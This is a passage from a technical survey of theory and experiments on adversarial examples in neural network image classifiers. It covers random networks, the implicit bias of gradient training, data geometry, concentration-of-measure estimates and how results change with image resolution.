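Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extend the result to any fixed number of layers, provided no layer is exponentially wider than another. The change that flips the output still has length of order $|x|/\sqrt{d}$, but the constant grows exponentially with depth.

The effect disappears in very deep networks. Bartlett and colleagues prove that when the number of layers grows like a power of $d$, a random network has a constant probability of computing a nearly constant function. Such a network is stable but useless as a classifier, since small changes to the input cannot flip the label and larger ones almost never can. This happens because each wide random ReLU layer reduces the angle between any two inputs. If two inputs start at right angles, the cosine of the angle between them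 rises from 0 to about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.996 after a hundred, when the last layer receives almost the same signal from both.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) covers networks that apply the same weights at every position of an image. The proof again uses concentration of measure, but now the network is random instead of the data. Rotating an input has the same effect on the probability of each label as drawing new weights, because the distribution of the weights is the same in every direction. A fixed input to a random network therefore behaves like a random input to a fixed network. If the activation is odd, meaning that $\psi(-s) = -\psi(s)$, negating an input negates its score. Each label then covers half of the rotated inputs, and almost all the rotated inputs lie near the boundary.

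For odd activations this argument works at any depth and width, so not all deep networks collapse as deep ReLU networks do. For ReLU networks, Daniely's proof still requires a fixed depth. The explicit constants are also loose. For a fully connected network with $d = 3{,}072$, the theorem guarantees that a change of at most 12 per cent of the input's length flips the classification for half of all draws, and a change of at most 24 per cent does so for 99 per cent of them. In the convolutional case, $d$ counts only the channels at each position. A colour photograph has three, which is too few for the theorem to guarantee a flip from a change smaller in length than the picture.

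### From random weights to fitted ones

A network with random weights is very unlikely to fit a given dataset. If the $n$ labels are coin flips, it gets them all right with probability $2^{-n}$. The theorem by Bubeck and colleagues for smooth activations may not hold on an exceptional set of weights with probability $\gamma$, and it requires $d$ to be at least of order $\ln^2(1/\gamma)$. For $d = 3{,}072$, ignoring constants, $\gamma$ can't be smaller than about $2^{-80}$. The networks that fit 100 random labels have probability $2^{-100}$, so they could all belong to the exceptional set. The random-weight theorems therefore show that instability is typical among all parameter settings, but not that it is typical among those that fit the data.

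Daniely and Schacham also tested trained networks, with two to eight layers, that classified MNIST digits as even or odd. Every image was scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 examples, gradient descent on the input changed the network's answer within a distance of a few units. The formula $|x|/\sqrt{d}$ gives 1 here, so these networks were somewhat more stable than random ones but failed on a similar scale. The experiment was small, and it does not show that trained networks fail for the same reason as random ones.

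### What gradient flow converges to

Theorems about trained networks usually replace gradient descent with gradient flow, in which the steps are infinitely small. They also use the logistic or exponential loss, which never reaches zero, so training keeps lowering the loss by enlarging the scores even after the network labels every training example correctly. The weights grow without limit, but their direction converges. Rescaling the parameters of a two-layer ReLU network does not change its labels, so its stability depends only on that direction.

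Lyu and Li, and also Ji and Telgarsky, identified this limiting direction. Write $\theta$ for the list of all parameters, $N_\theta(x)$ for the score and $y_i = \pm 1$ for the labels. The direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, known as the KKT conditions, of the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12|\theta|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example}.$$

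Gradient flow is therefore biased towards networks that reach a given score with small parameters. Researchers call this "margin maximisation", where the margin is the score relative to the size of the parameters, not the distance from an input to the decision boundary. The two margins agree for a linear classifier but can conflict for a ReLU network.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that when the training examples are nearly orthogonal, gradient methods lead to non-robust networks even though robust ones exist. The $m$ examples have length $\sqrt{d}$, and the number allowed depends on how nearly orthogonal they are. If they are exactly orthogonal and $d = 3{,}072$, the theorem covers up to 1,024 examples. Some two-layer network fits them all and withstands any change up to $\sqrt{d}/4$, or 13.9. But if each label applies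 to a fixed share of the examples, every network that satisfies the KKT conditions fails at a distance of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. The change that flips the label is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, subtracted from examples with label 1 and added to the others. It depends only on the data, so it works on every training example and every such network, whatever the width.

Vardi and colleagues ran experiments with more examples than their theorem permits, using up to $d^{1.5}$ random points in up to 1,000 dimensions, or about 32,000 points. At least 92 per cent of the points had scores within 10 per cent of the smallest. A single shared change, much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$, flipped the classification of all those points. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. This is consistent with the law of robustness, under which a large network may be stable but need not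 be.

### Nearly orthogonal clusters

Vardi and colleagues prove instability only at the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new inputs by replacing single points with $k$ clusters. Each cluster is a Gaussian cloud with one label, and the centres have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly orthogonal. The training set needs about $k\ln^2 d$ examples and may be far larger than $d$. With high probability, every KKT network then labels almost all new inputs correctly, but a change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips almost all of those labels. A network with one hidden unit per cluster is just as accurate and withstands changes up to $\sqrt{d}/8$. If the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example also withstands changes of the same order. In this setting, the implicit bias of gradient training both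 prevents harmful overfitting and produces the instability.

In a worked example, $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 100$, with 50 clusters for each label. The centres $\mu_j$ have length 100 and are orthogonal, so they are 141 apart. Noise with standard deviation 0.002 in each coordinate keeps the inputs within about 0.2 of their centres. These numbers meet the conditions set by Frei and colleagues, even if the centres are not quite orthogonal, and 8,500 training examples are enough.

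Consider two networks that fit these data. The dedicated network has one unit per cluster, with weights $2\mu_j/d$ and bias −1, and it adds the units for label 1 and subtracts the others. At a centre, one unit outputs 1 and the other 99 are off. The averaging network has only two active units and no biases:

$$F(x) = \max\Big(0,\tfrac1d\sum_{y_j=1}\mu_j\cdot x\Big)-\max\Big(0,\tfrac1d\sum_{y_j=-1}\mu_j\cdot x\Big).$$

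Its score at every centre is also 1 or −1.

Now suppose we take a centre with label 1, subtract 0.01 times each of the 50 centres with label 1, and add 0.01 times each of the other 50. This change has length $\sqrt{d/k} = 10$. In the averaging network, the first unit falls from 1 to 0.5 and the second rises from 0 to 0.5, so the score drops to zero and any further step in this direction flips the label. In the dedicated network, the one active unit falls only from 1 to 0.98 and the rest stay off. Flipping that network's label takes a change of length about 50.

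| | Averaging network | Dedicated network |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a centre with label 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score after the change of length 10 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Shortest change that flips the label | about 10 | about 50 |
| Smallest value of $\tfrac12\lvert\theta\rvert^2$ for these scores | about 0.14 | about 100 |

The last row shows why gradient flow's bias towards small parameters is harmful here. The averaging network needs far smaller parameters, partly because one unit serves 50 clusters and partly because it has no bias terms. But in the dedicated network, the bias terms keep the other 99 units off when the input moves a little. Without them, the averaging network responds to a small step towards any of the 50 opposing clusters, and an attacker can combine all 50 steps.

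The harm from averaging depends on the number of clusters. With two, $\sqrt{d/k}$ is 71, which is half the distance between the centres, so averaging does no harm. Even with 100 clusters, a random change of length 10 moves the averaging network's score by only about 0.01.

### Gradient descent and feature averaging

The KKT conditions describe a limit that training may approach very slowly, and they do not determine what each hidden unit learns. For the same kind of clustered data, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that each unit's weights converge to an average of cluster centres, as in the averaging network. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Feature Averaging* for ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps. They assume exactly orthogonal cluster centres of length $\sqrt{d}$, noise of standard deviation 1, fixed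 output weights and very small initial hidden weights. Each hidden unit learns to combine cluster centres in nearly equal amounts, and the resulting network is unstable at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

Li and colleagues also avoided this without adversarial training by training a two-layer network to identify which cluster an input came from, then grouping the clusters into the original two classes. They prove that the resulting classifier withstands changes of order $\sqrt{d}$, the best possible order. A unit that responds equally to 50 clusters is useful when they share a label, but it cannot help tell them apart. The inputs have the same geometry whether the network is trained on clusters or classes, so orthogonal clusters alone do not make the instability inevitable. More detailed labels also improved robustness in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

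### Data on a flat subspace

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, identify another mechanism, which does not depend on clusters or on where training ends. Suppose all the data lie in a linear subspace with $\ell$ fewer dimensions than the input space. As with the line of data in 10,000 dimensions, the part of the first-layer weights perpendicular to the data keeps its random starting values throughout training.

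At standard starting values, this leftover part gives the score a steep slope away from the data. If half the hidden units are active, the slope is at least $\tfrac12\sqrt{\ell/d}$ with high probability. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions hold 95 per cent of the variance in CIFAR-10. If the photographs lay entirely in those directions, $\ell$ would be 2,856 and the slope would be at least 0.48. If the score were also linear, an input with a score of 1 would be within about 2 of the boundary, while a typical input has length $\sqrt{d} = 55$.

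A steep slope alone does not guarantee that the label flips, because hidden units can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues do prove a flip, at a distance of order $\sqrt{d/\ell}$ times the score, in a single direction that works for every input. But their theorem requires $\ell$ to exceed 32 times the number of hidden units, multiplied by a logarithm, so with $\ell = 2{,}856$ it covers networks with at most eight hidden units. They regard this restriction as a limitation of their proof.

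Here too, a simple change to training improves stability. Reducing the standard deviation of the initial weights from $1/\sqrt{d}$ to about $1/d$ lowers the slope in directions perpendicular to the data to at most $1/\sqrt{d}$, which corresponds to changes of order $\sqrt{d}$, as large as the input. An $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights has the same effect because it shrinks the leftover part of the initial weights at every step. On MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights made the network more stable against unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data, but had almost no effect on attacks within the data's own subspace. This fits the theory of feature averaging, in which training starts from small weights and still produces an unstable network.

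### Gradient flow can also find a stable network

Min and Vidal later proved a positive result for the kind of data on which ReLU networks fail. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025), the data come from Gaussian clusters whose centres have length 1 and are orthogonal. They derive the largest $\ell_2$ change that any accurate classifier can withstand on these data, and prove that gradient flow on a two-layer network finds a classifier that withstands it, without training on adversarial examples or using any other defence. Min and Vidal note that, with centres of length 1, ReLU networks fail at a distance of order $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of clusters. The robust classifier's radius does not shrink in this way as clusters are added.

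Min and Vidal's network differs in its activation, a polynomial ReLU, which raises the output of the ReLU to a power $p$. In the worked example, suppose each cluster has its own unit with weights $\mu_j/d$, no bias and $p = 3$. The change of length 10 reduces the active unit from 1 to $0.99^3 = 0.97$ and raises each of the 50 opposing units to only $0.01^3$, for a total of 0.00005. Spreading an attack over many clusters no longer helps, and the shortest change that flips the label at a centre has length 71, half the distance between two centres. In the same network with $p = 1$, the ordinary ReLU, that length is 14.

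The power also affects which features a unit learns. With an ordinary ReLU, each cluster that activates a unit contributes equally to its weight update, so the weights move towards the average of those clusters' centres. With $p = 3$, a cluster's contribution is proportional to the square of the unit's current response to it, so a unit that starts slightly closer to one centre moves mostly towards that centre and specialises.

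### How slowly training reaches the limit

Gradient flow is an idealisation, and training may approach its limit too slowly for a guarantee about that limit to be useful. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies this in a very small case. The training data are two points on a line, −1 and 1, with opposite labels, and the network has two ReLU units. The best boundary is at 0, which gives both points a margin of 1. Once the network fits the data, both gradient flow and gradient descent converge to this boundary. But for almost every initialisation that fits the data, the margin after $t$ steps of gradient descent is still below the best margin by an amount of order $1/\ln t$.

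The boundary's position is the difference between the two biases divided by the difference between the two weights. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, and the denominator grows only like $\ln t$. In simulations with standard random starting weights, the constant was at least 1 in about 10 per cent of the runs that fitted the data. In those runs, bringing the boundary within 0.01 of its best position requires a denominator of about 100, and therefore more than $10^{40}$ steps.

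Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow and argue that larger networks are unlikely to improve on it. But the slow rate does not make the network unstable. With a step size of 0.05, the update rules put the boundary at about 0.09 after a million steps in a typical run of that unfavourable kind. The margin is then about 0.91, or nine-tenths of the best possible, which may be enough for a task that needs only a reasonable margin.

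Slow convergence also affects the negative results. The theorems by Vardi, Frei and their colleagues describe the same kind of limit, and Vardi and colleagues had to keep raising the learning rate in their experiments to get close to it. Li and colleagues' proof covers finite training time, so it is stronger evidence that training produces unstable networks on clustered data.

### Which assumptions decide the outcome

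| Result | Data | Network and training | Change that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | $m$ nearly orthogonal points of length $\sqrt{d}$ | ReLU, limit of gradient flow | Order $\sqrt{d/m}$ |
| Frei and colleagues | $k$ nearly orthogonal clusters, centres of length $\sqrt{d}$ | ReLU, limit of gradient flow | Order $\sqrt{d/k}$ |
| Li and colleagues | $k$ orthogonal clusters, centres of length $\sqrt{d}$ | ReLU, gradient descent from small weights, two labels | Order $\sqrt{d/k}$ |
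| Li and colleagues | The same | The same, but with a label for each cluster | Order $\sqrt{d}$ |
| Melamed and colleagues | A subspace missing $\ell$ dimensions | ReLU, standard starting weights, any training time | Order $\sqrt{d/\ell}$ times the score |
| Min and Vidal (2025) | Orthogonal clusters, centres of length 1 | Polynomial ReLU, limit of gradient flow | The largest possible |
| Smorodinsky and colleagues | Two points on a line | ReLU, gradient descent for $t$ steps | 1 minus order $1/\ln t$ |

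For orthogonal clusters with only two class labels, whether the trained network is unstable depends on the activation function. An ordinary ReLU lets many small responses add up, while a polynomial ReLU suppresses them. Instability with an ordinary ReLU also requires each class to contain many clusters that the labels do not distinguish. For data in a subspace, instability depends on the starting weights.

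Under their assumptions, the negative theorems by Vardi, Frei and their colleagues cover every network that gradient flow can converge to, so instability is typical of training outcomes regardless of the starting point. However, every theorem here about trained networks concerns a single hidden layer, and changing the activation or the labels can reverse the conclusion on the same inputs.

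## The case that real data allow stable classifiers

On clustered data, gradient training can fail to find a stable network that provably exists. The same could be true of photographs only if they allow a stable classifier. The concentration theorems rule one out when the data spread widely over the input space, so any reply to them has to rest on how real data are distributed. Researchers have worked out what conditions a distribution must meet for a stable classifier to exist, and have measured how closely image datasets meet them.

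### Classes that occupy a tiny volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, assume a stable classifier and derive what this implies about the data. They call a classifier robust at radius $\varepsilon$ with error $\delta$ if changes of $\ell_2$ length up to $\varepsilon$ can produce a wrong label for at most a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. This is the corrupted-instance definition, so inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any change also count as failures.

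A class with distribution $q$ in $n$ dimensions is localised, with constants $C$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if some set $S$ satisfies

$$q(S) \ge 1-\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Vol}(S) \le C e^{-n\varepsilon}.$$

Pal and colleagues use the term "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localised", because concentration of measure is a different property and works against stability.

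By the theorem, if a robust classifier exists, at least one class is localised, with $C$ equal to the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. If all $K$ classes are equally common, every class is localised, with $K\delta$ in place of $\delta$.

The proof starts with a class whose failure rate is at most $\delta$. At least one must exist because $\delta$ bounds the average. Let $A$ be the region with that class's label. The inputs that withstand attack lie in the core of $A$, at least $\varepsilon$ from its edge. If all the data lie inside a ball of radius 1, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which bounds the volume of the sum of two sets from below, implies that the core has at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ times the volume of $A$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $n = 3{,}072$, the core makes up less than one part in $10^{140}$ of that volume.

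The condition is easier to meet than this number suggests, because a ball of radius 0.9 also fills less than one part in $10^{140}$ of the unit ball. Pal and colleagues assume that the data stay at least $\varepsilon$ away from the edge of the unit ball, so every distribution they consider is localised if $C$ is the volume of the whole ball. Localisation is necessary for stability but far from sufficient. Suppose inputs fill the ball of radius 0.9 evenly and a plane through the centre separates two classes. Both classes are localised, yet nearly every input lies within 0.1 of the plane, and concentration of measure rules out a much better boundary.

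A useless classifier can also satisfy the theorem. Pal and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 95 per cent dogs and 5 per cent cats. A classifier that labels every picture "dog" is wrong on 5 per cent of them, and no attack can raise that figure, so it counts as robust at every radius with $\delta = 0.05$. Its "dog" region is the whole space, so $C$ is as large as possible, and the theorem implies very little about the dog pictures and nothing about the cats.

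### Room between the classes

Pal and colleagues prove that a stronger condition, strong localisation, guarantees that a robust classifier exists. A distribution is strongly localised if each class $k$ has a set $S_k$ that contains at least $1-\delta$ of the class's probability, and at most a share $\gamma$ of the class's probability lies within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' sets. Some classifier is then robust at radius $\varepsilon$ with error at most $\delta + \gamma$.

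The classifier gives label $k$ to every point that is within $\varepsilon$ of $S_k$ and not within $\varepsilon$ of any other class's set. An input in $S_k$ that is more than $2\varepsilon$ from all the other sets keeps its label after a change of length $\varepsilon$, because it is still within $\varepsilon$ of $S_k$ and still more than $\varepsilon$ from the rest. The classifier is stable because of the distance between the sets, regardless of their volume.

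One of Pal and colleagues' examples lies on the unit sphere, where the bound of Shafahi and colleagues applies to classes with a limited density. The first class surrounds a point $P$, and its inputs' distances from $P$ are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Its density is infinite at $P$, so the bound is vacuous. The second class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. Pal and colleagues put the decision boundary where the classes meet, at distance 0.1 from $P$. Half of the first class is then unstable at radius 0.05.

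Moving the boundary out to 0.8 from $P$ makes nearly every input in both classes stable at radius 0.6. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the second class lies close to the equator, about 1.57 from $P$, and the new boundary misclassifies so little of it that no feasible sample would contain a misclassified point. The class separation here is zero, as it was for the two boxes that touch at a corner.

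Pal and colleagues argue informally that photographs are strongly localised, because a change of length 0.1 to a picture of a dog is unlikely to make a human viewer see a cat. They add that the sets of dog and cat pictures may be so complicated that the boundary between them is computationally hard to find. Like Liu and Hansen's theorems, theirs proves that a stable classifier exists but provides no general method of learning one.

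For data near a few low-dimensional subspaces, they do provide a classifier. It approximates an image as a combination of a few training images and takes a majority vote among those images' labels. They prove that the selection of training images stays the same throughout a many-sided region around the image, so the label cannot change there, even under some large changes to the image. On MNIST digits scaled to length 1, the classifier was about 97 per cent accurate using 10,000 training images. They then attacked a network protected by randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. With changes of length 0.4 confined to those regions, the smoothed network did worse than chance. The comparison favours their classifier, because the attacks were restricted to regions where it is provably stable.

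### How far apart image classes lie

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the distance between classes in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They searched four image datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels, using the $\ell_\infty$ norm on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They then compared the distances with the attack radii that experimenters usually use.

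| Dataset | Closest pair of a test and a training image | Closest pair within the training set | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The SVHN figures leave out three of the 73,257 training examples: two copies of one picture with different labels, and one very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet's classes, has a similar handful of exceptions.

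Yang and colleagues call a distribution $r$-separated if inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. They prove that, for such a distribution, giving each point the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and stable at radius $r$. A change shorter than $r$ leaves an input less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other. For the CIFAR-10 training images, $r$ would be 0.106, or 27 of the 255 brightness steps, while the usual attack changes each coordinate by at most 8 steps.

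Applying this rule requires knowing the distance to every input that a class could produce, but a sample contains only some of those inputs. A new picture of a dog may be closer to some cat than to any dog in the training set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples, and that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. They argue that confusable pictures must at least be rare, because the test sets contained none apart from the exceptions.

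That argument is weaker in high dimensions, where random points are far apart whatever their labels. If we draw 50,000 points uniformly at random from the unit cube in 3,072 dimensions and label each by a coin flip, the closest pair will almost certainly be more than 0.9 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. By this measure the two classes look better separated than CIFAR-10's, but no classifier can predict the labels of new points better than chance. Wide gaps in a sample are necessary for $r$-separation but are only weak evidence of it. Better evidence is that people still give the same label to a photograph after it has been slightly altered.

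### The limit that concentration sets

Another approach estimates how unstable a classifier with some errors must be because of concentration of measure. The $\varepsilon$-expansion of a region is the set of inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. For a distribution $\mu$, let $h(\alpha,\varepsilon)$ be the smallest probability this expansion can have when the region has probability at least $\alpha$. If the region is the set of inputs a classifier gets wrong, its expansion contains every input that a change of size at most $\varepsilon$ can turn into an error. A classifier with an error rate of at least $\alpha$ therefore fails under attack on at least a share $h$ of inputs, so its robust accuracy, in the error-region sense, is at most $1-h$.

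Nobody knows $\mu$ for photographs or can search every region, so Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, replaced $\mu$ with a sample and considered only simple regions. For $\ell_\infty$ changes, they drew boxes around the densest clusters of training images and treated everything outside them as the error region. Such a region takes in few new images when it expands, because most images are deep inside the boxes. They proved that the best region of this kind approaches the true optimum as the sample and the number of boxes grow together, but their clustering procedure may not find that best region.

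On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per coordinate, the region grew from 5.94 to 18.13 per cent of the held-out images. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison misclassified 12.70 per cent of images without an attack and 52.96 per cent under attack. A region roughly as large as that network's set of errors grew only from 14.22 to 29.21 per cent. On MNIST, the trained network failed under attack on 10.70 per cent of images, much closer to the estimate of 8.28 per cent.

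Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, obtained a far higher limit by using half-spaces instead of boxes. Expanding a half-space produces another half-space, whose position is given by a simple formula. For example, the darkest 5 per cent of pictures by average brightness would form one such region. Changing every coordinate by 8 steps can add only pictures whose average brightness is at most 8 steps above the cut-off. Their search tries directions along which the pictures vary widely, because a fixed shift then adds fewer of them.

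The half-space found for CIFAR-10 contained 5.22 per cent of the data before expansion and 6.28 per cent after, so concentration alone allows a robust accuracy of more than 93.7 per cent. The search was also tested on Gaussian data with 784 coordinates, where theory gives the smallest possible expansion. A region with half the probability must grow to at least 84.13 per cent, and the search found one that grew to 84.18 per cent. The method with boxes found only regions whose expansions covered all the data.

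Both figures come from regions that the researchers found. A better region may exist, so apart from sampling error the true limit could be higher but not lower. This is strong evidence that concentration is not what makes CIFAR-10 networks unstable, but much weaker evidence that a stable network can be trained. The classifier behind the 93.7 per cent figure gives the true label to every picture outside the half-space, altered or not, and Prescott and colleagues note that it may not be learnable. The calculation also ignores the labels, so shuffling CIFAR-10's labels at random would leave the estimate unchanged.

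### Errors on ambiguous pictures

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object to the last of these features. Suppose the data come from two Gaussian clouds, one for each class, and the true boundary runs midway between them. The error region that expands most slowly is then a half-space on the far side of one cloud, where inputs are easiest to classify. A reasonable learning algorithm would not make its errors there, so the limit is too generous to describe the classifiers people train.

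They therefore restricted the search to regions of ambiguous pictures. They used a set of human judgements on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and defined a picture's label uncertainty as

$$1 - (\text{share of people who chose the official label}) + (\text{largest share for any other label}).$$

If 95 per cent of people choose the official label "cat" and 5 per cent choose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.1. An even split gives 1, and unanimous disagreement with the official label gives 2. More than 80 per cent of the images scored below 0.1. The images that leading robust networks misclassified averaged 0.17 to 0.23, so Zhang and Evans required an average of at least 0.17 in the error region.

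| Estimate for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Error region | After expansion | Robust accuracy that concentration allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, boxes | 5.94% | 18.13% | 81.9% |
| Prescott and colleagues, half-spaces | 5.22% | 6.28% | 93.7% |
| Zhang and Evans, ambiguous pictures only | about 8% | about 18% | about 82% |

At the same 8 per cent error rate, the estimate without the restriction was 90 per cent, and the best trained network of the time reached 66 per cent. The restriction accounts for about a third of the gap between that network and the earlier limit. Zhang and Evans describe 82 per cent as the most one can hope for, but their method doesn't support that claim, because they built the region from small cubes by a greedy search on 5,000 images, and a better search might find an ambiguous region that expands more slowly. The estimate also needs many human judgements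 per picture, which most datasets lack.

Ambiguity explains only a small part of the errors that attacks cause. When Zhang and Evans let one robust network decline to classify the most ambiguous 2 per cent of pictures, its robust accuracy on the rest rose from 59.5 to 60.4 per cent. Attacks still succeeded on about two in five of the clearer pictures.

### The same pictures at higher resolution

The concentration theorems are about what happens as dimension grows, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain very small images. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of dimension on three collections of larger images, which they shrank to several resolutions so that only the dimension and the amount of detail changed. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures made by ten image generators,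 and the task is to identify the generator.

They first measured localisation. For each class they found the smallest box that contained all its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary, and computed $\lambda = -\ln(\text{volume})/n$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. Since the whole cube has volume 1, $e^{-\lambda}$ is the typical length of the box's sides, as a share of the brightness range. The box has zero volume unless it contains more than $n$ images, and a 96-by-96-pixel image has 27,648 coordinates. They therefore produced at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing the originals, and limited this measurement to images of at most 96 by 96 pixels.

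| Average $\lambda$ of a class | 32 pixels | 48 pixels | 64 pixels | 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For VegSeed, the typical side fell from 45 per cent to 5 per cent of the brightness range. Even at $\lambda = 0.80$, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is informative only for changes that average about half the brightness range.

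Much of this localisation is common to all the pictures in a collection. At 96 pixels, $\lambda$ was 2.31 for VegSeed as a whole, which corresponds to a typical side of 10 per cent. A class box is thus about half as wide as the box for the whole collection, and the measurement does not show whether the class boxes overlap. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also make clear that the altered copies are not independent photographs. They used the copies to make the calculation possible and did not treat them as a faithful sample of the class.

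They then attacked 192 networks, each trained at a single resolution of 64, 128, 256 or 400 pixels. The networks used four designs, each with no defence, with adversarial training, or with one of two filters that clean the input (compression and denoising). For each network they recorded the mean square change per coordinate that was enough to fool it on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives the results for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions, converted to brightness steps and total length.

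| | Mean square change, 64 → 400 pixels | Typical change in brightness steps | Total $\ell_2$ length |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.00067 → 0.000043 | 6.6 → 1.7 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.00032 → 0.000057 | 4.5 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.000071 → 0.0000031 | 2.2 → 0.4 | 0.9 → 1.2 |

Adversarial examples became easier to make at higher resolution in the sense that each coordinate had to change less. The total length of the change grew, but more slowly than the length of the pictures. From 64 to 400 pixels a side, the number of coordinates rises 39-fold and the length of a picture about sixfold, while the successful changes became only 1.3 to 2.7 times as long. When Shafahi and colleagues enlarged digits by copying pixels, the necessary change grew in exact proportion to the length of the picture. The added detail in real high-resolution pictures therefore helps the attacker.

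An attacker who wants one particular wrong label needs a larger change, but not much larger. On VegSeed at 64 pixels, the mean square change, averaged over the possible targets, was 3.8 times that for an attack that accepts any wrong label. At 400 pixels, the ratio was 2.3. On Food-30 it fell from 3.6 to 2.6, and on ResynthDB it rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that the extra change needed, relative to an attack that accepts any wrong label, vanishes in high dimensions if every label keeps a fixed share of the cube and the class densities stay bounded. The falling ratios agree with the theorem but don't confirm its explanation, because the same researchers' measurements of localisation undermine the assumption about densities.

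### Localised pictures and unstable networks

These results weaken the geometric explanation because instability increased where that explanation's main assumption fails most clearly. The pictures were localised enough that volume did not rule out a stable classifier. The measured $\lambda$ was 1.82, while the Brunn–Minkowski argument requires only about 0.11 for stability against changes of length 2.9 in a cube with 12,288 coordinates. The most robust VegSeed network at 64 pixels failed under changes of that length.

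But the condition depends on the separation between classes as well as on volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not measure this separation, which they consider generally intractable for real images, so it is unknown whether their collections are strongly localised. Human judgement suggests that the collections of seeds and dishes are. ResynthDB is more doubtful, because the traces that distinguish one image generator from another may be so faint that a small change erases them.

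Localisation may even contribute to the instability of trained networks. If the data occupy a thin slice of the input space, the training examples do not determine how the score behaves away from that slice. The line of data in 10,000 dimensions was an extreme case of this. In the theorem by Melamed and colleagues, the boundary moved closer to the data as the number of unused dimensions grew. Pictures fill a smaller part of their space as resolution rises, which makes the concentration bound uninformative but could also make a trained network less stable. The June 2026 experiments did not test this.

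The size of the effect also does not identify its cause. Concentration theorems for a bounded density and theorems on random networks both predict that a change of roughly constant length is enough to change the classification at every resolution, which would reduce the mean square change 39-fold. The measured reductions were between 6-fold and 23-fold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the networks.

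One of their four designs uses CLIP, an image encoder pretrained on captioned pictures, and resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it. The encoder therefore receives the same number of coordinates at all four resolutions. Yet without any defence, the mean square change needed to fool this design fell by a factor of 7 to 26 from the lowest resolution to the highest. The dimension of the network's input therefore cannot explain the trend, at least for this design.

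## The case that instability is a rare failure that testing can miss

The concentration theorems and the theorems on gradient training describe networks that are unstable at most inputs. The oldest explanation of adversarial examples, by contrast, is that they are exceptions that ordinary testing misses. A later part of the cube theorem describes a network that is stable at every example in a large sample but unstable at a few inputs outside it.

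### Pockets of low probability

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found an adversarial example close to every image they tried, in every network they studied. This seemed to conflict with the networks' accuracy on new images. As a possible explanation, they suggested that adversarial inputs have extremely low probability, so a test set almost never contains one, but are "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so one lies near virtually every test image. They described these inputs as "pockets" that random sampling around an image seldom finds. They said they did not know how often such inputs appear.

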